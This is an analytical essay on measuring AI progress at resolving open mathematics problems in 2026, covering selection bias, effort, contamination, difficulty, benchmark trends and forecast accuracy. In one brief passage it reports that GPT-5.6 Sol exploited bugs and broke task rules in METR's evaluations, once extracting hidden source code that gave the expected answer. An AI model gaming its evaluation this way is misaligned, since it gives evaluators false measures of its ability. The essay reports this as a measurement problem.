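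Fable's five out of ten doesn't measure its success rate on open problems, because OpenAI had already removed the ones that Astra couldn't solve. The result does help show when models became able to solve such problems. One of the ten proofs builds on earlier work by Henry Yuen, who had tried GPT-5.5 on that problem a month before the release and found that it made little progress. Fable solved it in Alpöge's test. The mathematician Elliot Glazer suspected that the ten results came from a concerted effort to get the most out of the model, and that Astra was not a large step beyond GPT-5.6 Sol. If he is right, the date of the August release reflects when OpenAI chose to make that effort more than when AI became able to solve the problems.

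Rivalry also affects when results appear. A rumor about a competitor prompted the Navier–Stokes effort. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared on the same day, and Aaronson thinks their methods look similar. OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks and published it when Anthropic did, or the two companies may have finished their proofs at almost the same time. Outsiders can't tell which from the dates. A cluster of announcements in one week can therefore reflect when companies chose to publish rather than faster progress.

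Public models may not be far behind. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song also posted the first deterministic algorithm that finds a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point, in time proportional to the network's size. They credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that outsiders can use. ProofAtlas had listed the problem among its top 500 on 6 October. In this one case, people outside the companies used AI to solve a problem from that list about seven weeks after OpenAI's mass release.

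## How selection, difficulty and effort distort the rates

GPT-6 Astra's success rate ranged from 3 percent on Bloom's hard Erdős problems to 70 percent on First Proof, so a rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. The table compares those conditions for all six cases. Rates given "a year" are per problem-year of waiting, and the others are per problem tried.

| Case | Who chose the problems | Failures counted? | Budget per attempt | Human help | Risk of contamination | How solutions are checked | Rate |
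|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's conjectures | Wikipedia's editors | Only as years of waiting | Unknown | People alone at first, mixed in 2026 | Low, because the problems are famous | Experts, with Lean for some | 0.5% a year before AI, 3% a year since |
| Erdős problems website | Bloom | Only as years of waiting | Unknown | From almost none to most of the work | High | Volunteers, with Lean for some | 13% a year before AI, 25% a year since |
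| Sweeps of whole lists | Keepers of the lists, and volunteers who write Lean statements | Yes | $50 to a few hundred dollars, where known | None during the attempt | High for obscure problems | Experts or Lean | 0.6% to 44% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom | Yes | $300 and 72 hours | None | Low until solutions appear | Lean | 3% for the best model |
| Lists built to test AI | Mostly mathematicians | Yes, except on FrontierMath: Open Problems | $4 to $480 on First Proof | None on First Proof since its second round | Low, though similar proofs may be public | Referees or checking programs | 6% on HorizonMath, up to 90% on First Proof |
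| Company releases | The companies | For October, but only as a total | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for an average October result | Usually one prompt in October, more for some famous results | Unclear | Lean for 42% of October's results, experts for the rest | 9.3% in October, or 5.9% for full solutions |

The highest rates come from problems that somebody had already solved (First Proof) or that few people had tried (the conjectures about integer sequences). On problems that experts have worked on for decades, the best rate under a known budget is 3 percent. A forecaster who sees a high rate should therefore check whether the problems had already been solved, and how many people had tried them, before attributing the rate to the model.

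### Tao's complaints about the evidence

Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, presents the claim that AI can do research as a sentence with blanks to fill in: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, manage some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate. People who disagree about AI have often just filled in the blanks differently. A resolution rate fills in only the success rate.

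Most of the public evidence lacks information needed to interpret the rates. Tao complains that people announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much humans guided the work, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom sort these complaints into four shortcomings: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, human guidance and contamination. They add a fifth, that hardly anyone tests different models on the same problems under the same conditions.

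Unreported failures make a success rate look too high or leave it unknown. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted Tao describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He also said that AI models were very good at searching long lists for easy problems, so we can learn little from their successes about how they would do on a typical problem.

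Undisclosed effort has a similar effect. A company that makes ten attempts at each problem can report only the problems it solved, and its rate will look better than that of a company that tries each problem once.

Human guidance varied widely even among the famous results of 2026. Most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent. But Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to "judicious and patient prompting" by Alpöge. If Alpöge helped decide which approach to pursue, counting the proof as a success for AI alone credits the model with part of his work. Expert guidance is also scarce. A mathematician can spend weeks guiding a model through one conjecture, but not through each of 4,000, so guided and unguided successes should not be combined in one rate.

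Without a comparison between models, it is hard to tell when they gained an ability. For example, Alpöge had to test Claude Fable 5 to show that a public model could already solve half of the problems in OpenAI's August release.

Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a benchmark with a fixed list, a fixed budget and no human help corrects all of these distortions except contamination. Contamination depends on which problems are on the list, and choosing open problems only partly prevents it.

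### Contamination as a spectrum

Adamczewski and Bloom place solutions on a spectrum from copied to original. At one end, the model reproduces a proof from its training data. Aletheia's answer to Erdős problem 1089 was probably close to this end. Further along, the model adapts a single published argument, as in the First Proof answers that applied Schwartz's work on the Möbius band in a new setting. Towards the other end, the model combines known results and techniques that nobody had put together before.

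That last kind of work can be real research, because much of what mathematicians publish is work of that kind. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that a small change everybody had missed may solve even a famously difficult problem.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis shows how hard it is to classify a result. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They quote one reader who saw "nothing much" original in it. Yet Calegari had thought nobody would prove this result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. If combining two known methods can prove such a result, a measure of research ability should count that kind of work.

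Whether a model copies or recombines matters for a forecast because copying can only resolve problems whose solutions already exist, and the supply of forgotten solutions runs out. Recombining can resolve any problem that existing methods can reach, and nobody knows how many of those there are. Neither ability guarantees that AI can resolve a problem that needs a new theory. Tao points out that AI models learned from theories that human mathematicians built and rebuilt over centuries, so a high rate of recombination today may be partly due to that earlier work.

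One could test for copying by giving the problem to an older model whose training data ends before the relevant papers appeared. The test is conclusive only if the older model succeeds, because if it fails and the newer model succeeds, the newer one may just be better.

### A list that slows down while AI stays the same

Every catalogue mixes easy and hard problems, and this alone can make a constant ability look like a declining one. Take a list of 100 problems, of which 80 are easy, with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and 20 are hard, with a hazard rate of 0.02. The expected number still open after t years is

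80 × e^(−0.5t) + 20 × e^(−0.02t).

Subtracting each year's figure from the one before gives the number of resolutions.

| Year | Resolved that year | Still open at the end | Share of open problems that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.9 | 68.1 | 29% |
| 2 | 19.5 | 48.6 | 40% |
| 3 | 12.0 | 36.7 | 51% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 24.7 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 16.9 | 97% |

The count falls by more than 60 percent between the first year and the third because the AI has already solved most of the easy problems, even though its ability has not changed. The first-year rate also overstates later progress. That year had 31.9 resolutions in about 83 problem-years, a rate of 0.385 a year, which implies a half-life of 1.8 years. Projecting that rate forward gives only two problems still open after ten years, when the true number is 17.

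The same effect can hide real progress. Suppose a better model arrives at the start of the second year and doubles both hazard rates. The list yields 31.4 resolutions that year, almost the same as in the first. Something like this probably happened on the Erdős website, where the quarterly count fell from 52 to 31 while the results became far more impressive.

One remedy is to sort the problems by difficulty before anyone tries them and report a rate for each group. In this example, the hard group's rate would double from 2 to 4 percent a year, but with 20 hard problems, expected resolutions would rise only from 0.4 to 0.8 a year. Detecting that change would take years of data or several hundred hard problems.

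Sorting problems by difficulty is also hard to do well. Epoch AI sorts the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems into tiers by who would care about a solution. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area, a "major advance" would get the attention of people across a field as broad as number theory, and a "breakthrough" would interest most mathematicians. These tiers measure importance rather than difficulty, and an important problem can have an easy solution, as the short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture shows.

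Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, expects a slowdown like the table's across mathematics as a whole. He argues that once AI has settled practically every question mathematicians now find interesting, progress will fall to the speed at which people can find new ones. AI could pose new problems, but Davies doubts that people would understand or care about them. He may be right about the interesting questions, but a large number of open problems remain. Left to Solve, a website that gives open problems to volunteers' AI agents, lists 57,410 of them. OpenAI's roughly 234 full solutions from October equal 0.4 percent of that number.

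### When more attempts look like more ability

More frequent attempts can just as easily be mistaken for better AI. A problem's hazard rate is roughly the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that one attempt succeeds, so it can rise because people try more often. In the example of 100 problems, suppose people triple their attempts in the second year with the same AI. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, both hazard rates triple, and the yearly counts become 32, 39 and 9.

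In the second year, an observer would report that AI was accelerating, and in the third, that it had hit a wall. Neither would be true. (A real increase would be smaller, because repeated attempts by one model usually succeed or fail together.)

Attempts clearly increased in 2026, though nobody knows by how much. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August. Only 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution. Greater openness may explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of a sixfold increase in four months. In June the International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI.

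Left to Solve shows effort unusually clearly because it publishes activity that most people keep private, including the attempts that contributors hand back. On one day in late 2026, agents belonging to 119 people took on 1,109 problems and produced 357 proofs that Lean accepted. Most of these proofs were of known results that had not yet been formalized in Lean, and none of the site's open problems had been resolved there by then. The number of accepted proofs is therefore a poor measure of how fast open problems are being solved.

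The 1,109 includes known results, so it can't serve as a denominator for open problems. But it shows how quickly volunteers can raise the number of attempts. A few hundred people with subscriptions could change next month's count more than a modest improvement in the models would.

Measuring the rates can also change which problems get attention. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and thinks AI is particularly likely to trigger it because the industry has a financial incentive to pursue achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote. If companies direct their models at famous lists because journalists and forecasters watch them, the resolution rate on those lists will overstate progress on unlisted questions.

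### One idea that resolves many problems

The calculations so far treat problems as independent, but a new method often resolves several related ones. Suppose that ten of the 20 hard problems in the example depend on one missing idea, and that the chance of finding it is 2 percent a year. The expected number of resolutions doesn't change, but all ten problems are now resolved in the same year. If the idea is found in year ten, the list will have about ten resolutions that year instead of the expected 0.7.

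An observer would see one success cause a fifteenfold jump. Bloom's list could produce a smaller jump of this kind. If one insight resolved even two or three of its seven Sidon problems, it would noticeably raise a score as low as 3 percent.

Related successes also make a rate less certain than its sample size suggests. OpenAI's October rate has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points if the 4,000 problems are independent. If the problems came in groups of four that were either all solved or all unsolved, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, which is still small. Dependence matters much more for short lists and for counts that cover only a few weeks.

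Reporting the number of distinct ideas alongside the number of problems solved would help, though counting ideas would take expert judgment. Adamczewski and Bloom say that whether two proofs are really different is a subtle and subjective question.

### How much faster than people?

All these distortions come together when somebody tries to say how much AI has sped mathematics up. People and AI systems resolved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures in about two months. At AI Impacts' half-life of about 100 years, or 0.69 percent a year, the expected number is

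68 × 2/12 × 0.0069 ≈ 0.08.

The observed number is more than 200 times as large. Luck cannot plausibly explain this gap, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

| Human rate | Where the rate comes from | Expected in two months | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | Wikipedia's conjectures, 2022 to 2025 | 0.06 | 300 |
| 0.7% a year | AI Impacts' half-life | 0.08 | 220 |
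| 1% a year | Hisano and Sornette | 0.11 | 150 |
| 4% a year | Erdős website, if two thirds of the solutions were old | 0.45 | 38 |
| 13% a year | Erdős website, every change to "solved" | 1.5 | 12 |

The 13 percent is almost certainly too high for this purpose, because it includes rediscovered solutions and many obscure questions. Wikipedia's conjectures are a closer match, though some of them are probably harder than a typical problem on Bloom's list. A 40- to 300-fold speed-up seems reasonable. To narrow that range, Bloom could apply the same standard to the problems that were open in January 2024 and count those that people had solved by August 2025.

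The speed-up also depends on the two-month window, which contains OpenAI's October release. The published count was still 17 in late November, so over three months the speed-up on AI Impacts' baseline falls from about 220 to 140. But Bloom could choose only from problems that were still open, which lowers the speed-up by leaving out AI's earlier successes. AI had already resolved three famous problems (90, 146 and 183) that might otherwise have qualified.

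Part of the ratio is effort. It helps to write

speed-up = increase in effort × increase in results per unit of effort.

Nobody knows how much of the speed-up comes from more effort and how much from more results per unit of effort. Suppose that in an ordinary two months, mathematicians put the equivalent of one person-year into these 68 problems, and that AI companies and hobbyists put in the equivalent of 20. A speed-up of 220 would then mean 20 times the effort and 11 times the results per unit of effort. If the effort were 100 times greater instead, AI would be only about twice as productive per unit of effort as the mathematicians.

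An increase in results per unit of effort is a better sign that the pace will last than an increase in effort, because a company can raise its effort a hundredfold in one month but can't easily do so again the next. Which factor contributes more may not matter for forecasting how soon AI will resolve the rest of the list, since cheap effort is one of the main things AI offers.

Comparing each older list with its own past gives much smaller speed-ups. The rate of resolutions rose about sixfold for Wikipedia's conjectures and about doubled for the Erdős website. Both figures average over a year in which AI was weak at the start and strong at the end, so they understate the pace in the autumn, which is nearly all that the figure from Bloom's list covers.

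### Problems that people named in advance

The famous problems that AI companies solved in 2026 may just have been the ones that happened to be easy for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI and is quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, grants that this was a reasonable suspicion about earlier results. He argues that November's proof was different because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one whose solution by AI should alarm them. According to Yudkowsky, only a week before the announcement, forecasters expected it to remain unsolved until 2035.

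Naming a target in advance protects against choosing the problem after seeing the answer. But a single target is a weak basis for a rate, so it makes sense to look at the whole list it belongs to. By the summer of 2026, the seven Millennium problems had been open for a combined total of about 160 problem-years since 2000, and people had resolved one, the Poincaré conjecture. That rate of 0.6 percent a year is close to the estimates from Wikipedia.

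AI then resolved two of the remaining six, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, between September and November. At the human rate, the chance of two or more resolutions in a whole year would be about 1 in 1,400. The human rate rests on a single event, so the true chance could be much higher, but even at 3 percent a year it would be only about 1 in 70.

This argument rules out only one kind of selection, in which the companies choose which problems are on the list. They could still choose how much to spend on each problem, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. The two proofs show that AI can resolve problems of the highest standing, but not how often it would succeed on such problems with an ordinary budget.

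### Other attempts to put a number on 2026

Counts of open problems solved in the same autumn can differ by a factor of ten or more, even without mathematical errors, because writers often disagreed about what to count. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls frontier AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems and estimates that AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved "dozens" in the last few months. Häggström writes that each of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October solved a well-known open problem, but the release covered 372 problems, and OpenAI claimed full solutions to about 234 of them.

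Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, measures waiting time instead, counting 26,000 years of it "answered or claimed in nineteen months". That is equivalent to 520 problems that had each waited 50 years. Giving older problems more weight is reasonable because they were harder for people. But the Riemann hypothesis then counts as much as about 17 questions from a decade ago, whether or not it was harder for AI. The total also mixes claims with confirmed answers. Above all, it has no denominator, since it leaves out the years that unsolved problems have waited. Because the total is cumulative, it would go up even if AI were getting worse.

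The estimates from fixed lists are less striking but easier to interpret. The rise from 9 to 30 percent on the integer-sequence conjectures is probably closer to what people mean by progress in AI than a 220-fold speed-up over human history is.

### What a usable rate should disclose

The Leiden Declaration, as Tao quotes it, asks authors to include a section on the tools and computing resources they used. That would be a good start for an individual paper, but a resolution rate requires more information, most of it about attempts that never become papers.

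| What to publish | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The list of problems, fixed and dated before the first attempt | Adding or dropping problems after seeing the results |
| The number of attempts at each problem, including failures | Treating one success in ten tries as one in one |
| The budget per attempt and the total spent | Mistaking higher spending for higher ability |
| The prompts and any human help along the way | Crediting the AI with an expert's ideas |
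| The model's training cutoff and what it could look up | Counting a copied proof as a new one |
| What counts as a success, and who or what checked it | Mixing special cases or misread questions with full solutions |
| Which successes depend on the same idea | Mistaking one advance for ten |
| An older model's results under the same conditions | Mistaking an easier list for a better model |

FrontierMath Erdős already meets most of these requirements. OpenAI's October release meets fewer of them. For example, its compute figure is an average over the successes.

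Some of this information takes a lot of work to produce, especially the expert judgments about which solutions share an idea. A list of the problems a model failed to solve is easy to publish, and it may be the most valuable item for a forecaster, because anyone could then give the same problems to the next model, with the same budget, and count how many it solves.

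## Open-problem rates beside benchmark trends

Benchmarks are cheaper to run than lists of open problems, and researchers were tracking them well before AI resolved any listed problem. A resolution rate is therefore worth tracking as an early warning only if it changes before the benchmarks do or shows something they can't. Three benchmarks cover the period in which AI began to resolve listed problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 tests hard mathematics with known answers, METR's time horizons measure mostly software work, and the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects.

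### What the three benchmarks measure

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 43 problems that mathematicians wrote for the test, 41 of them private. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model taking the test can run Python code and submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. Software checks that answer against the known one. The model doesn't have to prove anything, so a correct guess earns full marks.

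The Tier 4 trend has a break in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected twelve of the original 50 problems and removed seven. A month earlier, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Before the corrections, a model could find the right answer to a faulty problem and get no credit. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent on the old version, which is 18 of the 48 problems that were then private. If the model got no credit on the faulty problems, those 18 came from about 30 sound ones, and its real success rate was closer to 60 percent. The later rise to 98 percent therefore came partly from repairing the test.

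OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems, but this access does not seem to have raised its model's score. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 problems and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses ability as a length of time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which in its simplest form is

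chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work, and AI agents usually finish much faster than people do. Nor does a horizon of two hours mean that every two-hour task is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks around that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

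The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a professional. The projects include 3D design, architecture, video, data analysis and web applications (Import AI, 2026). *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety, July 2026) reported a score of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index came out. The newer models also had better software around them, which probably explains some of the gain.

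### Benchmarks and open problems on one time line

| Period | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Time horizon | Remote Labor Index | Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to August 2025 | 6% | About 1 hour, then 2 h 17 min | | |
| October and November 2025 | 13%, then 19% | | 2.5% | AI finds forgotten solutions |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | | About 5 hours | | First accepted new solution, Erdős problem 728 (4 January) |
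| February to June 2026 | 38% | About 12 hours | 4% | First prominent solution, the unit distance conjecture (20 May) |
| July 2026 | | | 16% | Jacobian conjecture |
| August and September 2026 | 98% | | | OpenAI's ten results (1 August) and Navier–Stokes (8 September) |
| October and November 2026 | | Up to 27 hours | 41% | First mass release, 372 problems (6 October), and the Riemann hypothesis (20 November) |

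Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* records that o4-mini was the best model on the day Tier 4 launched in July 2025, with 6.25 percent, or three of 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six in October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nine in November. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that the token budget rose tenfold that month, so more computing may account for part of the increase. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 percent, which is 40 of the 41 private problems in the new version.

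*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizons of 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 27-hour figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new and harder tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41 percent on the Remote Labor Index and GPT-6 Astra about 21 percent. Within about two months, Astra scored 98 percent on hard mathematics with known answers, about 21 percent on freelance projects and 3 percent on Bloom's hard Erdős problems.

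### Which series moved first

A simple way to compare the series is by when each had doubled from its starting value. The time horizon had doubled by August 2025, Tier 4 by October 2025 and the Remote Labor Index by July 2026. The count of solved open problems starts at zero, so it can't double, but the first accepted new solution came in January 2026. By this comparison, solutions to open problems came after the rise in the mathematics and software benchmarks and about six months before the rise in the freelance work benchmark.

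The order changes if the threshold is a 10 percent success rate. Tier 4 passed that level in October 2025 and the Remote Labor Index in July 2026. Three months later, OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 9.3 percent of the problems tried, even counting partial solutions. But on the much easier conjectures about integer sequences, models released by May 2026 had already reached 30 percent. Open problems can therefore appear to lead or lag, depending on which list is chosen.

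Tier 4 scores gave the earliest useful warning that AI would soon resolve open problems. They had tripled by November 2025, before anyone had published a new AI solution to an Erdős problem, and had reached 38 percent before the unit distance result, which Quanta Magazine describes as historically significant. Time horizons had been rising for longer, with a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). But a measure that always rises gives little warning unless you know which level matters, and nobody had said in advance that a 12-hour horizon would correspond to research mathematics.

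The open problems tested whether AI's ability would carry over to questions without known answers. The benchmarks could not test this, since the person who wrote each Tier 4 problem already knew its answer. Problem 728 showed that the ability sometimes did carry over, on a small scale, and the unit distance conjecture showed that the results could matter. By the time *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on the Jacobian conjecture in July, it was hard to deny that AI could settle some questions people cared about.

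The six-month lead over the freelance index is the best evidence that open problems are a leading indicator of wider automation. But it comes from a single sequence of events, and the same few companies built the models behind every column. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted and where software can check answers. Mathematics may have moved first simply because it is easy to train on, in which case we can infer little from its lead about how soon other work will follow. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

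Some forecasters seem to have put more weight on other evidence. On 10 November, five weeks after OpenAI's mass release, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their stated reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

### How precisely the dates can be compared

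Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, that pace would give

12 × 2^(9/3.6) ≈ 68 hours

by November, two and a half times the 27 hours reported. This does not have to mean that progress slowed, because the November tasks were different and harder. Cotra gives the 95 percent range for the 12-hour figure as 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that its older tasks can't measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

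Cheating adds to the problem. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or broke the rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less secure, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 is worth

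3.6 × log₂ 2.3 ≈ 4.3 months.

If the time horizon leads or lags another series by about three months, the gap could be an artifact of how people timed the tasks.

### How steady progress can produce a sudden run of solutions

The same steady improvement can produce different curves on a benchmark and on a list of open problems. Scores on a benchmark with known answers rise towards 100 percent, where they can no longer reflect further improvement. The share of open problems solved can stay near zero for years and then jump, and nobody knows its maximum because some of the problems may be impossible to settle.

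Suppose each problem has a difficulty, and an AI resolves it once its ability reaches that level. Ability starts at a and grows by g per quarter. If F(d) is the share of problems with difficulty d or less, then

share resolved after t quarters = F(a + gt).

The number of problems resolved per quarter is approximately the total number of problems, times g, times the density of problems at the current level of ability. If g is constant, the count rises and falls only because some levels of difficulty have more problems than others.

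In the following invented example, ability rises by one unit a quarter. The benchmark's difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The 1,000 open problems are harder on average, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Quarter | Ability | Benchmark score | Open problems resolved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9% | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
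| 4 | 5 | 75% | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 91% | 23 |
| 6 | 7 | 98% | 159 |
| 7 | 8 | 99.6% | 500 |

Ability grew by the same amount every quarter, but no open problems were solved for most of a year, and then 1, 22, 136 and 341 were. To someone watching only the open problems, this looks like a breakthrough. The benchmark shows the growth much earlier, but its scores are close to the maximum by the time open problems start being solved in large numbers.

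Solutions will probably come in bunches, because mathematicians remove the problems they can solve, so the easiest problems left on a well-studied list are near the limit of what people have managed. An AI slightly below that limit solves almost none of them, but a small improvement may let it solve many. The Erdős website, by contrast, contained easy problems that had been neglected, which is probably why the first new solutions were to problems listed there.

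Even METR's tasks are somewhat bunched in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, was much harder.

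Real thresholds are less sharp than those in the example, as GPT-5's mixed results on two-hour tasks show. If luck adds a spread of one unit to each attempt, the open problems behave as though the standard deviation of their difficulty were √2 instead of 1. One pass through the list at ability 5 then resolves 17 problems instead of one, and a pass at ability 6 resolves 79 instead of 23. Luck brings the first successes earlier and makes the jump less abrupt, which helps anyone looking for a warning.

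The difficulty of open problems may also be clustered. As of July 2026, Epoch AI observed that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had applied known techniques. If problems that need a new theory form a separate and much harder group, solutions could stop once the problems that known techniques can solve run out, even while AI ability keeps rising.

The model fits the order of events in 2026, but the October jump could also reflect greater effort. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published the results together, which would look sudden even if older models could already have solved some of them, as Claude Fable 5 could with half of the August problems. If GPT-5.6 Sol resolved almost none of the 372 problems with the same budget, a threshold would be the better explanation, but if it resolved a third of them, much of the jump would be due to effort.

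### Forecasts of when AI would solve open problems

Several forecasting questions from these years can be scored. A common score is the squared error (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve a Millennium problem before July 2025? | By mid-2025 | 1% | No | 0.00 |
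| Will AI solve a Millennium problem before 2030? | July 2025 | 31% | Yes | 0.48 |
| Will AI solve the next Millennium problem to fall? | November 2025 | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
| Will FrontierMath: Open Problems show at most one AI solution on 1 May 2026? | By May 2026 | 63% | Yes | 0.14 |

The questions are from *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, isinlor (2020) and Metaculus. With OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 counted as a solution by AI, the average squared error is 0.25, the same as answering 50 percent every time would give.

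Forecasters did well on questions where little happened, but they underestimated progress when there was a lot of it. This pattern comes from only four questions, two of which depend on the same proof. But Manifold traders also guessed too low in April 2026, when they gave AI a 29 percent chance of solving at least one of 129 major conjectures before 2027.

Changes in forecasts over time are more revealing. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when AI will solve a Millennium problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal.

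| Date of forecast | Median | Chance before 2030 | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | December 2033 | 39% | 10% |
| August 2025 | August 2035 | 27% | 7% |
| June 2026 | December 2035 | 27% | 9% |

The annual rate in the last column, which assumes a constant hazard until 2030, hardly changed in eighteen months, while AI went from no new solutions on these lists to refuting the unit distance conjecture. The median forecast date moved two years further into the future. At 9 percent a year, the chance of a solution in the three months after June 2026 was about 2 percent, but OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes in September. The requirement of journal publication, which can take years, partly justifies the low rates, but it applied equally to all three forecasts. Only 14 to 18 people took part, so a few inattentive forecasters could explain the lack of movement.

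Some people expected more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the launch text for its list of open problems, said AI would likely "soon" solve problems no human had solved. This proved right within months, but it can't be scored because it gave no date or probability. Naskręcki's forecast of more than a thousand proved conjectures a month was too high for October, when OpenAI's release contained about 234 full solutions. Answering nearly every current question by the end of 2026 is not feasible.

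Forecasting benchmarks was easier because forecasters could extend a trend. In January 2026, Cotra noted that time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. Recent progress looked faster, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, that forecast looked much too conservative to Cotra. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, though the change of tasks makes the agreement less impressive. Forecasters could not have extended a trend in solved open problems, because the count was zero until January 2026.

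### What a fair test of lead and lag would need

A fair test would give several generations of models, from early 2025 to the present, the same frozen list of open problems and the same fixed budget per attempt. The same models would also take the three benchmarks. Plotting every score against the model's release date would remove the effects of publication delays, mass releases and changes in effort. The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as movement, for example a score of 5 percent, because that threshold affects the order in which the series start to move.

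Telling a success rate of 3 percent from one of 6 percent would take about 750 problems per model by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference). At $300 per attempt, that is $225,000 per model, or $1.35 million for six generations. Giving every model the same problems would somewhat reduce the number of problems needed. The whole Erdős website has only 645 open problems, so a test restricted to hard and important ones would probably have to combine several catalogues.

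Existing problem sets provide parts of such a test. FrontierMath Erdős has the frozen list and the fixed budget, but four of its five models scored zero, so there is no curve to compare with benchmark trends. On HorizonMath, the number of open problems solved rose from three to six between two models. The set of 492 integer-sequence conjectures comes closest, because it is large and easy enough that every model scored well above zero.

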